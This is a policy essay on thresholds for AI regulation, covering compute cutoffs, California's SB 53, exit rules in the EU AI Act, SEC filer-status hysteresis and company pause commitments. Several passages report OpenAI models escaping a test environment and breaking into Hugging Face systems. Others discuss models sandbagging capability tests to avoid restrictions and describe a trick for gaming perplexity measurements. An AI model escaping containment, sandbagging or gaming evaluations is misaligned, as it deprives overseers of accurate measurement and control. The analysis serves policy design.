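David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs on 30 November 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he said the threshold is about 100 times below the leading models, which use roughly 10²⁷ FLOPs. The rules would then apply to developers of less capable systems, and large companies could absorb the costs more easily than small ones.

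The point about costs holds if the duties cost every developer the same, because they then add proportionally less to the cost of a larger run. Heim and Koessler put the price of a 10²⁵ FLOP run at about $7 million, so duties costing $1 million would add 14%. For a run 100 times as large, at the same price per operation, they would add 0.14%.

The factor of 100 is less convincing. McCandlish's figures and Sacks's can both be right, since a few very large models may use 10²⁷ while most of Anthropic's use less than 10²⁶. But then many leading models use less than ten times 10²⁵. Differences in compute also overstate differences in ability, because ability grows much more slowly than compute. Under the scaling law that Pistillo and Villalobos use, 100 times more compute halves a model's prediction error.

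Much of the disagreement is about which duties should begin at the compute threshold. If crossing 10²⁵ FLOP required only a notice and a short report, the threshold would serve as a filter and cost a small developer little. Heavier duties could apply only after tests showed dangerous abilities, or only to developers above a certain revenue, as in California. A revenue test protects small companies from the expense, but a model's danger doesn't depend on the size of the company that made it. Test results would be a better basis for exemptions, if the tests are reliable.

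### An incident that California's law did not cover

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked the state in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

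Whether an incident must be reported depends on more than compute. Most of the events that SB 53 defines as critical safety incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophe. A break-in that harms nobody physically can therefore go unreported even if the model is far above 10²⁶ FLOP, and lowering the compute threshold to 10²⁵ would not change that. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) says that one such break-in was reportable in the EU and that OpenAI disclosed it to the European regulators, but adds that future incidents may not be reportable.

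California's governor, Gavin Newsom, then asked a panel of experts how to update the state's laws. According to Johnson's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), the panel's work followed several high-profile cyberattacks by AI agents. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), which announced the results in November, proposes wider incident reporting, state safety standards for all AI companies, independent testing at every stage from training to deployment, and a power to order an emergency shutdown.

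Baseline standards for every company would remove the cliff at the bottom of the scale, since nobody could avoid them by training a smaller model. They would also cover thousands of developers whose products pose no catastrophic risk, so their cost would matter much more than the cost of a rule for a few large labs. The standards are still only recommendations. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that in early December Newsom was planning an executive order that would let state agencies prepare for the new rules before lawmakers passed them.

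### Why bunching would be hard to see

It would be useful to know whether developers already keep models just below the thresholds. The method economists use to detect similar behavior in tax returns is unlikely to work here because there are too few models. Pistillo and Villalobos counted about 20 above 10²⁵ FLOP at the end of 2024.

Suppose that 40 models lie between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ FLOP, spread evenly on a scale where each tenfold increase takes up the same distance. The band from 8 × 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ should then contain

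40 × log₁₀(1.25)/2 ≈ 1.9

models. Chance alone would put five or more there about 5% of the time, so five is roughly the smallest number that would count as evidence of bunching by the usual standard. If avoidance doubled the expected number to 3.9, researchers would still find five or more only about a third of the time. An excess of 13%, which Dharmapala could detect among American companies, would be a quarter of one model here.

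The problem is worse because developers don't publish the compute of many models, so outsiders estimate it from clues such as the number of chips and the length of training. If these estimates are typically off by a factor of two in either direction, only about one in eight of the models that are really in that narrow band would appear to be in it. The others would be scattered on both sides of the line, so the spike would no longer be visible.

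Researchers also lack a stable baseline for comparison. Dharmapala could use company sizes from before the law existed, but few models had reached 10²⁵ FLOP before the AI Act, and typical training compute has changed every year since. Developers also choose how much compute to use for practical reasons, such as how many chips they have, which can create clusters unrelated to any law.

The lack of visible bunching is therefore very weak evidence that developers ignore the thresholds. A regulator with access to records could learn more from individual cases, for example by comparing a developer's early training plans with the final run to see whether the planned size shrank after the legal team got involved. It could also calculate the run's total compute both from chip hours and from the numbers of parameters and tokens, much as researchers exposed French under-reporting by comparing two counts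 of the same employees. The two totals won't match exactly, but a large difference that always favours the developer would deserve an explanation.

### Cutoffs on measured ability

Some cutoffs depend on what a model can do in tests. Several developers have policies to add safeguards when a model reaches a set level of ability, for instance in helping to make biological weapons. Such a cutoff doesn't go out of date when training becomes more efficient, but test results are much less certain than a compute total.

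Suppose the cutoff is a success rate of 50% on a set of dangerous tasks, and a model completes 45 out of 100. The 95% confidence range runs from about 35% to 55%, so the result doesn't show that the model is below the cutoff. To be 95% sure of that, the tester would need 41 successes or fewer. With 400 tasks, 183 successes (just under 46%) would be low enough.

Real measurements can be much less precise. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, estimated in November 2025 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had an even chance of completing software tasks that take a person 4 hours 49 minutes. The 95% range ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. With a cutoff of eight hours, the best estimate would have been well below the limit, but the true value could easily have been above it.

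If tests can't show whether a model is above or below the cutoff, the burden of proof determines whether it is restricted. The model would be unrestricted under a rule that restricts models once tests show they are above the cutoff, but restricted under a rule that releases models once tests show they are below it. A developer that wants to avoid restrictions therefore has a reason to run small tests under the first rule and large ones under the second.

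Running more tests doesn't correct errors that all point the same way. A score shows what a model did under certain conditions, and poor instructions, missing tools or too little computing time can only make it understate the model's ability. If weak testing lowers scores by 10 percentage points, a model with a true success rate of 55% scores about 45%. Testing it on ten thousand tasks would narrow the range to between 44% and 46%, making the wrong answer look very certain. The error may be large, since a model given little compute during testing may perform like one trained with a hundredth of the compute.

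Deliberate underperformance, known as *sandbagging*, has the same effect. The developer can cause it, or the model can if it has learned that a high score leads to restrictions. *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij et al., 2024) showed that language models, when told to, can score worse on questions about dangerous knowledge while keeping their scores on general questions. The experiment doesn't show that models do this unprompted, but it does show that a normal general score doesn't guarantee an accurate score on dangerous abilities.

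A sensible response is to set the cutoff below the level that would be unacceptable, leaving a margin for anything the testers may have missed. The margin could be smaller if outside testers gained from finding the highest score rather than a low one, and had enough time, access and computing power to try seriously.

### A threshold met on expected progress

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for how much AI speeds up AI progress, which applies if the speed-up is either observed or expected. In November 2026 the company declared that it had met this threshold. In its amended share-offering document of 10 November, it said it based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

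Five days earlier, METR had published its own estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based partly on Anthropic's internal data. METR found that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. It also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

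The two accounts rely on different evidence. The rate of improvement is fairly easy to observe, but AI's contribution to it is harder to measure because nobody can see how fast the same researchers would have worked without AI. A company that waited for proof of that contribution could stay below a threshold based on it for a long time without hiding anything.

Acting on expected progress avoids that wait and is the right response to delay, for the same reason that a gate should restrict an agent before its score reaches the limit. If safeguards take six months to build and a model's ability is rising, developers have to start building them six months before the model needs them.

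However, forecasts are hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic used its forecast to conclude that it had crossed the threshold, but another company with the same data could forecast slower progress and stay below it. METR could see some of the internal evidence, but Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative from the public version, saying that this information could help other developers move faster. Other researchers therefore can't repeat the full assessment. A rule that allows forecasts probably needs an outside reviewer who can see all the evidence and declare the threshold met.

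### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the yardstick.

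To calculate it, a tester gives the model a text and records the probability the model assigned to each token that actually came next. With N tokens and probabilities p₁ to p_N,

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N)/N).

Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities a model gives to successive tokens, and lower perplexity means better prediction. If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens.

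Perplexity is useful as a risk signal partly because it changes smoothly as a model improves. It also reflects better data and methods as well as more compute, so it avoids much of the drift that affects a compute threshold. Its sampling noise is very low. If −ln p typically varies by 3 from token to token, averaging over a million independent tokens leaves an error of 0.003, or about 0.3% of the perplexity. The real error would be larger because neighbouring tokens are not independent, but a tester can easily reduce it by using more text.

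The companies would first have to agree on units. Different models split text into tokens of different lengths, and longer tokens are harder to guess. A perplexity of 4 on tokens averaging four characters represents the same skill as a perplexity of 2 on tokens averaging two. Measuring uncertainty per character makes the scores comparable.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

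A developer could game a perplexity test by mixing the model's predictions with random guessing, at 90% to 10%. With 100,000 possible tokens, the random part adds almost nothing to any one of them, so a token that had a probability of 0.50 would now have 0.45. Perplexity would rise by about 11%, for example from 2 to 2.22. Under the scaling law that Pistillo and Villalobos use, the model would look as if it had been trained with about 2.6 times less compute. But its first choice of token would never change, so a user who always takes that choice would notice no difference. A tester with full access to the model could find and reverse this trick, but subtler ones, such as leaving out training on the kind of text used in the test, would be harder to undo.

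Kaplan's other objection would apply even if every company were honest. Perplexity mainly measures what a model learns from predicting text, but reinforcement learning can make a model much better at coding or long tasks without improving its predictions of ordinary text. He argued that a limit on perplexity would therefore push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Nvidia responded similarly to the first American export rule when it slowed only the links between its chips.

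Unlike that rule, an agreement between AI companies could apply when a model crosses any one of several limits, such as those on perplexity, training compute and performance on tests of long tasks. A developer would then have to stay within all three limits to avoid triggering the agreement. The agreement would also catch more models by mistake, so it would need a quick way to clear a model that had crossed only one limit for a harmless reason.

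## Legal rules for entering and leaving a tier

If a restriction can be applied to a company or a model by mistake, there needs to be a way to lift it. Laws outside AI have long had rules for leaving a tier as well as entering one, and several of these rules are forms of hysteresis, though they aren't called that.

### Company and banking law

The $75 million threshold that some American companies tried to stay below applies only to entering the tier. Under the SEC's *§ 240.12b–2 Definitions* (2024), a company becomes an *accelerated filer* when its public float reaches $75 million, but stops being one only when the float drops below $60 million. For *large accelerated filers*, the two figures are $700 million and $560 million. Accelerated filers have to publish their annual reports sooner than smaller companies, and most must also have an auditor check their internal controls. Most companies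 with revenue below $100 million are exempt from accelerated filer status.

Until 2020, the exit figures were $50 million and $500 million. The SEC's *Accelerated Filer and Large Accelerated Filer Definitions* (2020) raised them to 80% of the entry figures, because the old exit figures kept more companies in the stricter classes than the agency had intended. The agency kept a gap between the entry and exit figures because frequent changes of class would confuse investors and force companies to keep revising their reporting schedules.

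The table follows a hypothetical company with revenue above $100 million that starts outside the class. The last row shows a different remedy, in which the company changes class only after two consecutive years on the other side of a single $75 million line.

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Float ($ million) | 72 | 78 | 71 | 77 | 66 | 58 | 74 | 80 | 82 |
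| In the class, one line at 75 | no | yes | no | yes | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| In the class, enter at 75 and leave below 60 | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| In the class, two years in a row | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

The gap between 75 and 60 cuts the number of changes from five to three, but it keeps the company in the class for six years instead of four. The SEC estimated that dropping the auditor's check saves $210,000 a year, so the two extra years cost the company about $420,000. Its investors get audited controls for those two years.

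Under the two-year test, the company changes status only once. The result also depends heavily on the company's initial status. If it had already been in the class, with a float above $75 million the year before, it would have stayed there for the first five years on the same nine figures.

The SEC wants to switch to such a test. Its *Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations and Simplification of Filer Status* (May 2026) proposed merging most of the classes and raising the line for large accelerated filers to $2 billion. There would be no lower exit line. A company would change class only after two consecutive years above or below $2 billion, and it would calculate its value from its average share price over ten trading days instead of the price on one day. The agency objects to the present exit lines mainly because they add complexity to a system that already has five overlapping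 classes.

*SEC Proposes Rules Simplifying Filer Status Determinations and Increasing Disclosure Accommodations* (2026), a law firm's summary published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, points out that companies would always have at least a year's notice of a possible change in status. This notice would also slow the response, so a company whose float has fallen below the threshold would keep paying for fuller reports for another year, and investors in a company that has grown past it would wait another year to get them.

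There is little direct evidence of how many tier changes the exit lines have prevented, but the SEC's figures suggest that a company's float can easily cross a 20% gap in a year. The float grew by 20% or more at 44% of the large accelerated filers that reported one in both 2024 and the year before, though that was a good year for shares. The exit lines probably stop changes caused by small movements and do little about larger ones. Floats also tend to persist from one year to the next, so most companies are in no danger of repeated changes under any of these rules.

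European law relies more on waiting periods. Under the EU's Accounting Directive, a company counts as small if it stays within at least two of three limits on assets, turnover and number of employees. If it goes over the limits or back under them, its treatment changes only if it stays there for two consecutive financial years.

American banking law has different tests for entry and exit. Under rules that the Federal Reserve adopted in 2019, a bank holding company enters the lowest tier of stricter supervision when its assets average at least $100 billion over four quarters, so one or two very high quarters can be enough. It leaves only after reporting less than $100 billion in each of four consecutive quarters, so a single quarter at $101 billion restarts the count. AWS likewise designed its trust tiers to restrict quickly and release slowly.

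The EU's Digital Markets Act goes furthest in this direction. It presumes that a company is a *gatekeeper*, with special duties towards competitors and users, if the company is large enough and its platform has had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in each of the last three years. A gatekeeper that loses users keeps its status until the European Commission decides otherwise, much as a boiler that has tripped its safety switch stays off until someone resets it by hand. The Commission has to review each gatekeeper at least every three years, and can reconsider sooner if the facts change substantially.

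### Leaving the EU's systemic-risk class

A lower exit line would be useless for a compute threshold, because a finished model's training compute never falls. Under the EU's AI Act, a model that has crossed the threshold has three possible ways out of the class:

- **Contesting the classification.** Besides sending its two-week notification, the developer can argue that its model "exceptionally does not present systemic risks", according to Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*.
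- **Asking for reassessment.** Article 52 of the Act lets a developer ask the Commission to look again, at the earliest six months after the Commission designated the model. The developer needs objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since then, and the Commission may decline to reassess. After a refusal to lift the designation, the developer has to wait another six months.
- **A change in the threshold.** The Commission has a duty to update the threshold when technology makes this necessary.

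The six-month wait protects the Commission from repeated requests, but a developer may have replaced its model before it can make the first request. The wait applies to models that the Commission has designated by its own decision. The article sets no matching timetable for a model that entered the class because of its compute, so it is unclear when a developer whose first arguments failed could try again.

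Raising the threshold could remove many models from the tier at once. If the Commission tripled it, a model trained with twice the compute of the present threshold would lose the presumption of systemic risk, although the model had not changed. The Commission would do this through a *delegated act*, which is much quicker than passing a new law. A delegated act takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object within three months, a period they can extend to six.

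Whether to raise or lower the threshold is harder to settle than the procedure for changing it. In 2025, a Commission spokesperson told Pinsent Masons that many models were probably above the threshold, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less compute. The first point favours a higher threshold and the second a lower one. The spokesperson also wanted benchmarks of what models can do.

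### "Has trained" and last year's revenue

California's SB 53 has no reassessment procedure like the European one, so how a developer can leave the tier depends on how it interprets the law's definitions. The California Department of Technology quotes the law as defining a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model and who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold.

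Read literally, the words "has trained" cover a company permanently, since a company that trained one such model in 2026 will still have trained it in 2036. Coverage based on intention is easier to reverse. A company that starts a run intending to pass the threshold is covered from the start, but if it abandons the run halfway, it has not used enough compute and no longer intends to, so it would seem to leave the class.

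The definition also leaves open whether a company stays covered after deleting its only frontier model, and whether the status passes to a buyer. Because a frontier developer is defined by its frontier models, raising the compute threshold might end coverage for companies whose models fell between the old and new thresholds.

The latch has limited practical effect, because a company that has moved on to smaller models would keep the status but have few duties under it. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the transparency report is due when a developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, and the incident reports also concern frontier models.

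A frontier developer can move in and out of the heavier duties because they depend on whether its revenue passed $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Suppose its revenue over five years is $480 million, $520 million, $490 million, $530 million and $510 million. It would count as a large developer in the years after the second, fourth and fifth, but not in the years after the first and third. Each time it enters the class, it must have a published risk framework and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from its internal use of models. The definition does not address whether it may withdraw the framework in the year it drops out. An exit threshold of $400 million would have kept the company in the class after it first entered, while requiring two consecutive years above $500 million for entry would have kept it out until after the fifth year.

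Few developers are likely to hover around $500 million at the moment, because revenue in the industry is growing fast. A company that depends on a few large contracts or sells an affiliate could. Any company near the threshold may also be briefly unsure each January which side it is on, until it closes its books for the previous year.

### California's yearly review

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* requires the Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions to keep them focused on the frontier. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple that judgement is, and whether outsiders can check it. If a federal law adopts a definition, the department must align the state definition with it as far as the state law's purposes allow.

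None of the listed factors concerns how often a company's status might change or how it could leave a class. But a two-year revenue test would fit the aim of early notice, since a company would know a year ahead that it might enter one.

The department can only recommend changes to the definitions, and the Legislature must pass a bill to make them. An earlier version of SB 53 would have let the state's Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lawmakers replaced that power with the yearly report to address the bill's opponents. The Attorney General could have acted faster than the Legislature, but a company planning next year's training run would have been less certain where the threshold would be.

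A threshold could instead follow a formula. Without one, the SEC's $700 million threshold has stayed the same since 2005, and the share of companies above it has grown from 18% to 35%. Congress avoided this for another class of company by requiring its revenue limit to be adjusted for inflation every five years.

Indexing a compute threshold would require a measure of training efficiency, which people disagree about much more than they do about prices. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP should fall to about 3.5 × 10²⁵ after two years if efficiency doubles every 16 months, but to 1.25 × 10²⁵ if it doubles every eight. Whoever chose the index would be making much the same decision as a regulator who changed the threshold directly.

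### When companies may lift their own safeguards

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve policies in which AI companies set their own thresholds and safeguards. Nine had conditions for halting a model's deployment, eight for halting development, and all twelve provided for their own revision. METR's list of nine elements that the policies tend to share does not include conditions for removing a safeguard.

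The policies do specify how a halt ends. OpenAI, for example, does not deploy a model that has reached its "High" threshold until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. The model can be released once safeguards are ready, even though it is as capable as before.

Removing the safeguards later is a separate decision from imposing them. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections against misuse for biological and other weapons, although it had not established that the model needed them. It said it might remove or adjust them if further testing showed that the model was below the threshold. This is a sensible way to handle an uncertain measurement, but Anthropic would run the tests and interpret the results itself.

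OpenAI's policy allows it to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided OpenAI says so publicly and judges that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk. An internal advisory group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. A model could therefore lose some of its safeguards without any new evidence about the model itself.

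Anthropic's policy also shows that a company can change a rule before the rule ever requires it to stop. In METR's December 2025 comparison, Anthropic was one of the eight companies with conditions for halting development. In February 2026, it dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally. It argued that stopping alone while less careful developers continued could make the world less safe.

Critics saw the change as evidence that the company's promises were weak. In November 2026, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accusing it of racing to build self-improving AI while warning against it. The organisers cited the February decision among their reasons, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026).

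Anthropic's argument has some force, since a pause by one of several close competitors would delay the most capable models only slightly. But this was equally true when Anthropic first made the commitment. A promise to pause is most useful when pausing would set the company back, which is also when the company has the strongest reason to revise the promise.

A company could make such promises more credible by letting policy revisions that add safeguards take effect at once, while requiring, say, six months' public notice before any revision that removes them. The company could still change its mind, but it could not drop a rule as soon as the rule became inconvenient. Giving an outside body a veto over removals would be a stronger check, if the company were willing to accept it.

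### Pauses of fixed length

Anthropic did slow down later that year, in a different way. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced three measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*:

| Measure | When it ends |
|---|---|
| A delay to pretraining the next model | After at least six weeks, in January |
| A wait before using each new frontier model for capabilities research | After 14 days |
| A pause in the general release of new frontier models | When the company's misuse filters have improved |

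The two waits have a set length, while the end of the pause in releases depends on evidence. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay, which was meant to give the company time to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continued during the delay. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

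How much a fixed wait achieves depends on how fast evidence arrives. Suppose a new model has a serious fault, and the testers have the same chance of finding it each day. If the search takes ten days on average, the chance of finding the fault within 14 days is

1 − e^(−14/10) ≈ 75%.

If a fault takes sixty days on average to appear, the chance of it appearing during the wait is only 21%, and the wait ends whether or not it has. A fixed wait suits faults that routine testing exposes quickly, but it is much less effective for a model that misbehaves only in rare situations or after months of use.

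A pause that ends on a set date doesn't require anyone to agree on what the evidence shows. The date is public, so outsiders can see whether the company kept to it, and the pause can't become permanent through neglect. A pause that ends on evidence avoids releasing a model with a known fault, but it gives the company a reason to accept weak evidence. "When the filters have improved" has this problem, since almost any improvement would satisfy it. The condition would be easier to check if Anthropic named a test in advance, such as the share of misuse attempts the filters must stop.

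A company could combine the two kinds of pause. It would wait at least 14 days, keep waiting until the model had passed a named set of tests, and publish its reasons if it had not decided after three months.

*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes ways the American government could slow AI development, with different rules for when the restrictions end. A temporary pause on improving frontier models would last until the government had other measures ready. A rolling limit would let companies use a model to automate AI research only if it had finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months, which is about twenty times as long as Anthropic's 14-day wait. The restriction on each model would end on a known date, so it couldn't switch on and off repeatedly, and a newer model would always be under restriction. If a company finished a new model every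 three months, its automated research would use a model about three versions behind its newest. But the restriction would end on schedule even if testers had found the model to be dangerous.

Lifland and colleagues consider a ceiling on risk the ideal rule, but the hardest to carry out. Independent assessors would estimate how much risk each company was creating, and the government might require each company to stay below a 1% existential risk per month. A company that stayed exactly at that ceiling for a year would run a risk of 1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11%, which is a lot to permit. The rule would also need a separate, lower threshold for resuming work. Without one, a company near 1% could stop and restart every month if the assessors' estimates moved by a few tenths of a percentage point. Lifland and colleagues also acknowledge that such subjective estimates would do more damage in the hands of an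 incompetent or malicious government.

### Ending a shutdown order

Two of the powers the Governor of California proposes, an emergency shutdown order and a cap on the development and use of AI that designs its own successors, would need their own release rules. A law creating these powers would have to say how an order ends as well as when the state may issue one.

A month without incidents would not justify lifting a shutdown, since a model that is switched off causes none. The company should have to identify and fix the cause, then show in a closed test environment that the model no longer does what led to the order. The model could then return in stages, first to a small group of users and then to everyone, and the state could stop it again if the fault reappeared.

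Someone also has to be responsible for deciding. The company has a strong financial interest in an early release, and the official who issued the order may be reluctant to admit it was a mistake or to take the blame for a second incident. Independent testers could report on the evidence, and a separate panel or a court could decide.

The order should also have a deadline, so that it doesn't last indefinitely by default. Rather than release the model automatically at the deadline, the law could require a hearing within, for example, 14 days, where the state would have to present evidence to justify continuing the order. A hospital or power company that depends on the model would also need to know roughly how long it would be without it.

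If the order covers only the named model, the company could evade it the next day by releasing a slightly retrained version. But an order covering every model with the same origin may shut down ones that don't have the fault. A workable compromise might be to cover derived models by default and exempt each one if the company shows that it lacks the fault.

A cap on self-improving AI is a continuing limit that isn't tied to a single incident, so there may be no fault to fix. The condition for lifting it has to depend on progress in safety research, such as whether outside evaluators can reliably detect a model that sabotages work on its successor. The government would probably do better to raise the cap in steps than to lift it all at once. It should lower the cap again only when the evidence has become clearly worse, because laboratories plan their computing months ahead and changing the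 cap at every review would disrupt their work without making anyone safer.

### Making the step smaller

Better exit rules don't stop a developer from deliberately staying just below the threshold. Preventing that requires making the increase in duties at the threshold smaller or less certain. The options below reuse the invented figures for the European threshold, $3 million in duties and $100,000 for each extra 1% of compute. With these figures, a developer that would otherwise exceed the threshold by up to 30% has a reason to stop at it.

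Duties that increase gradually with compute can remove the incentive to stop at the threshold. If their cost rose evenly from zero to $3 million over a range of more than 30% above the threshold, each extra 1% of compute would add less than $100,000 in duties. A developer that gains $100,000 from each extra 1% would then always profit by going further. In general, the phase-in range must be wider than the range in which developers would hold back if the full duties applied at the threshold.

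Some requirements can grow in this way, such as the number of hours that outside testers spend on a model, but a duty to report serious incidents can't. Measurement is also a problem, because the Commission's 30% margin for compute estimates is as wide as the whole stretch, so a developer could argue that its model falls almost anywhere on it.

Several smaller steps are easier to administer. Three steps of $1 million each, spaced well apart, would leave three ranges of 10% in which developers would shrink their models to stay below a step. The total width is the same as with a single large step, but no developer would shrink its model by more than 10%, whereas the single step might have led it to shrink the model by 30%.

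**Phased duties** take effect over time. The SEC's proposal would give every newly listed company five years before it could become a large accelerated filer, whatever its size. The wait would give young companies time to hire people and build systems, but it would also exempt some very large ones. The SEC estimates that 88 more companies would be large accelerated filers if the wait stayed at its present 12 months.

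Five years would be far too long for AI, since a model at the frontier when it crossed the threshold would be obsolete by the time its developer had any duties. Tying each duty to a stage in the model's life would make more sense. A short notice could be due before training, safety tests before release, and an outside audit after a year of wide use. The first duty would take so little work that few developers would shrink a model to avoid it, though a developer that planned ahead would still consider the later duties.

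A tier is harder to escape by adjusting one number if the rule uses several criteria. The EU's test for small companies, which requires a company to meet two of three criteria, is a useful example. If each criterion independently had a 10% chance of putting a company on the wrong side, two or more would do so only about 2.8% of the time. For AI, the three criteria might be training compute, test results and number of users. These would not be independent, since larger models tend to do better in tests and attract more users, so errors would fall by less. The developer of a model with few users could also escape the tier by keeping compute just below the threshold, even if tests had found the model dangerous. A very bad test result should therefore be enough on its own to place a model in the tier.

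**Designation below the threshold** reduces the benefit of stopping just short of it. The European Commission can classify a model as posing systemic risk based on its size, training data, number of users and other criteria. Suppose a developer that stopped just short of the threshold had a 50% chance of designation anyway. Stopping would then save it an expected $1.5 million instead of $3 million, and the range in which stopping was worthwhile would shrink from 30% to 15%. Developers not trying to avoid the law would face the same uncertainty. Published examples of what led to past designations would reduce it.

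All of these changes make the law harder to follow, and critics can fairly say that this defeats the purpose of a threshold. The SEC's classes became complicated through decades of separate adjustments for smaller companies, each with a reasonable aim. This complexity would hurt small developers most, because they have the fewest lawyers.

Extra criteria and steps also give companies more to lobby about. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lawmakers responded to opponents' concerns about SB 53 by raising the revenue threshold, dropping a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, and cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Keeping the law simple would not have prevented this, because the revenue threshold was already a single number.

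The two objections apply more strongly to some remedies than others. A sliding scale of duties needs a precise measurement and a schedule that companies can dispute line by line, and designation depends on an official's judgement. A two-year test on revenue needs only one more year of a figure that every company already calculates. It would stop a single good or bad year from imposing or removing a developer's duties, though the jump in duties at the threshold would be just as large.
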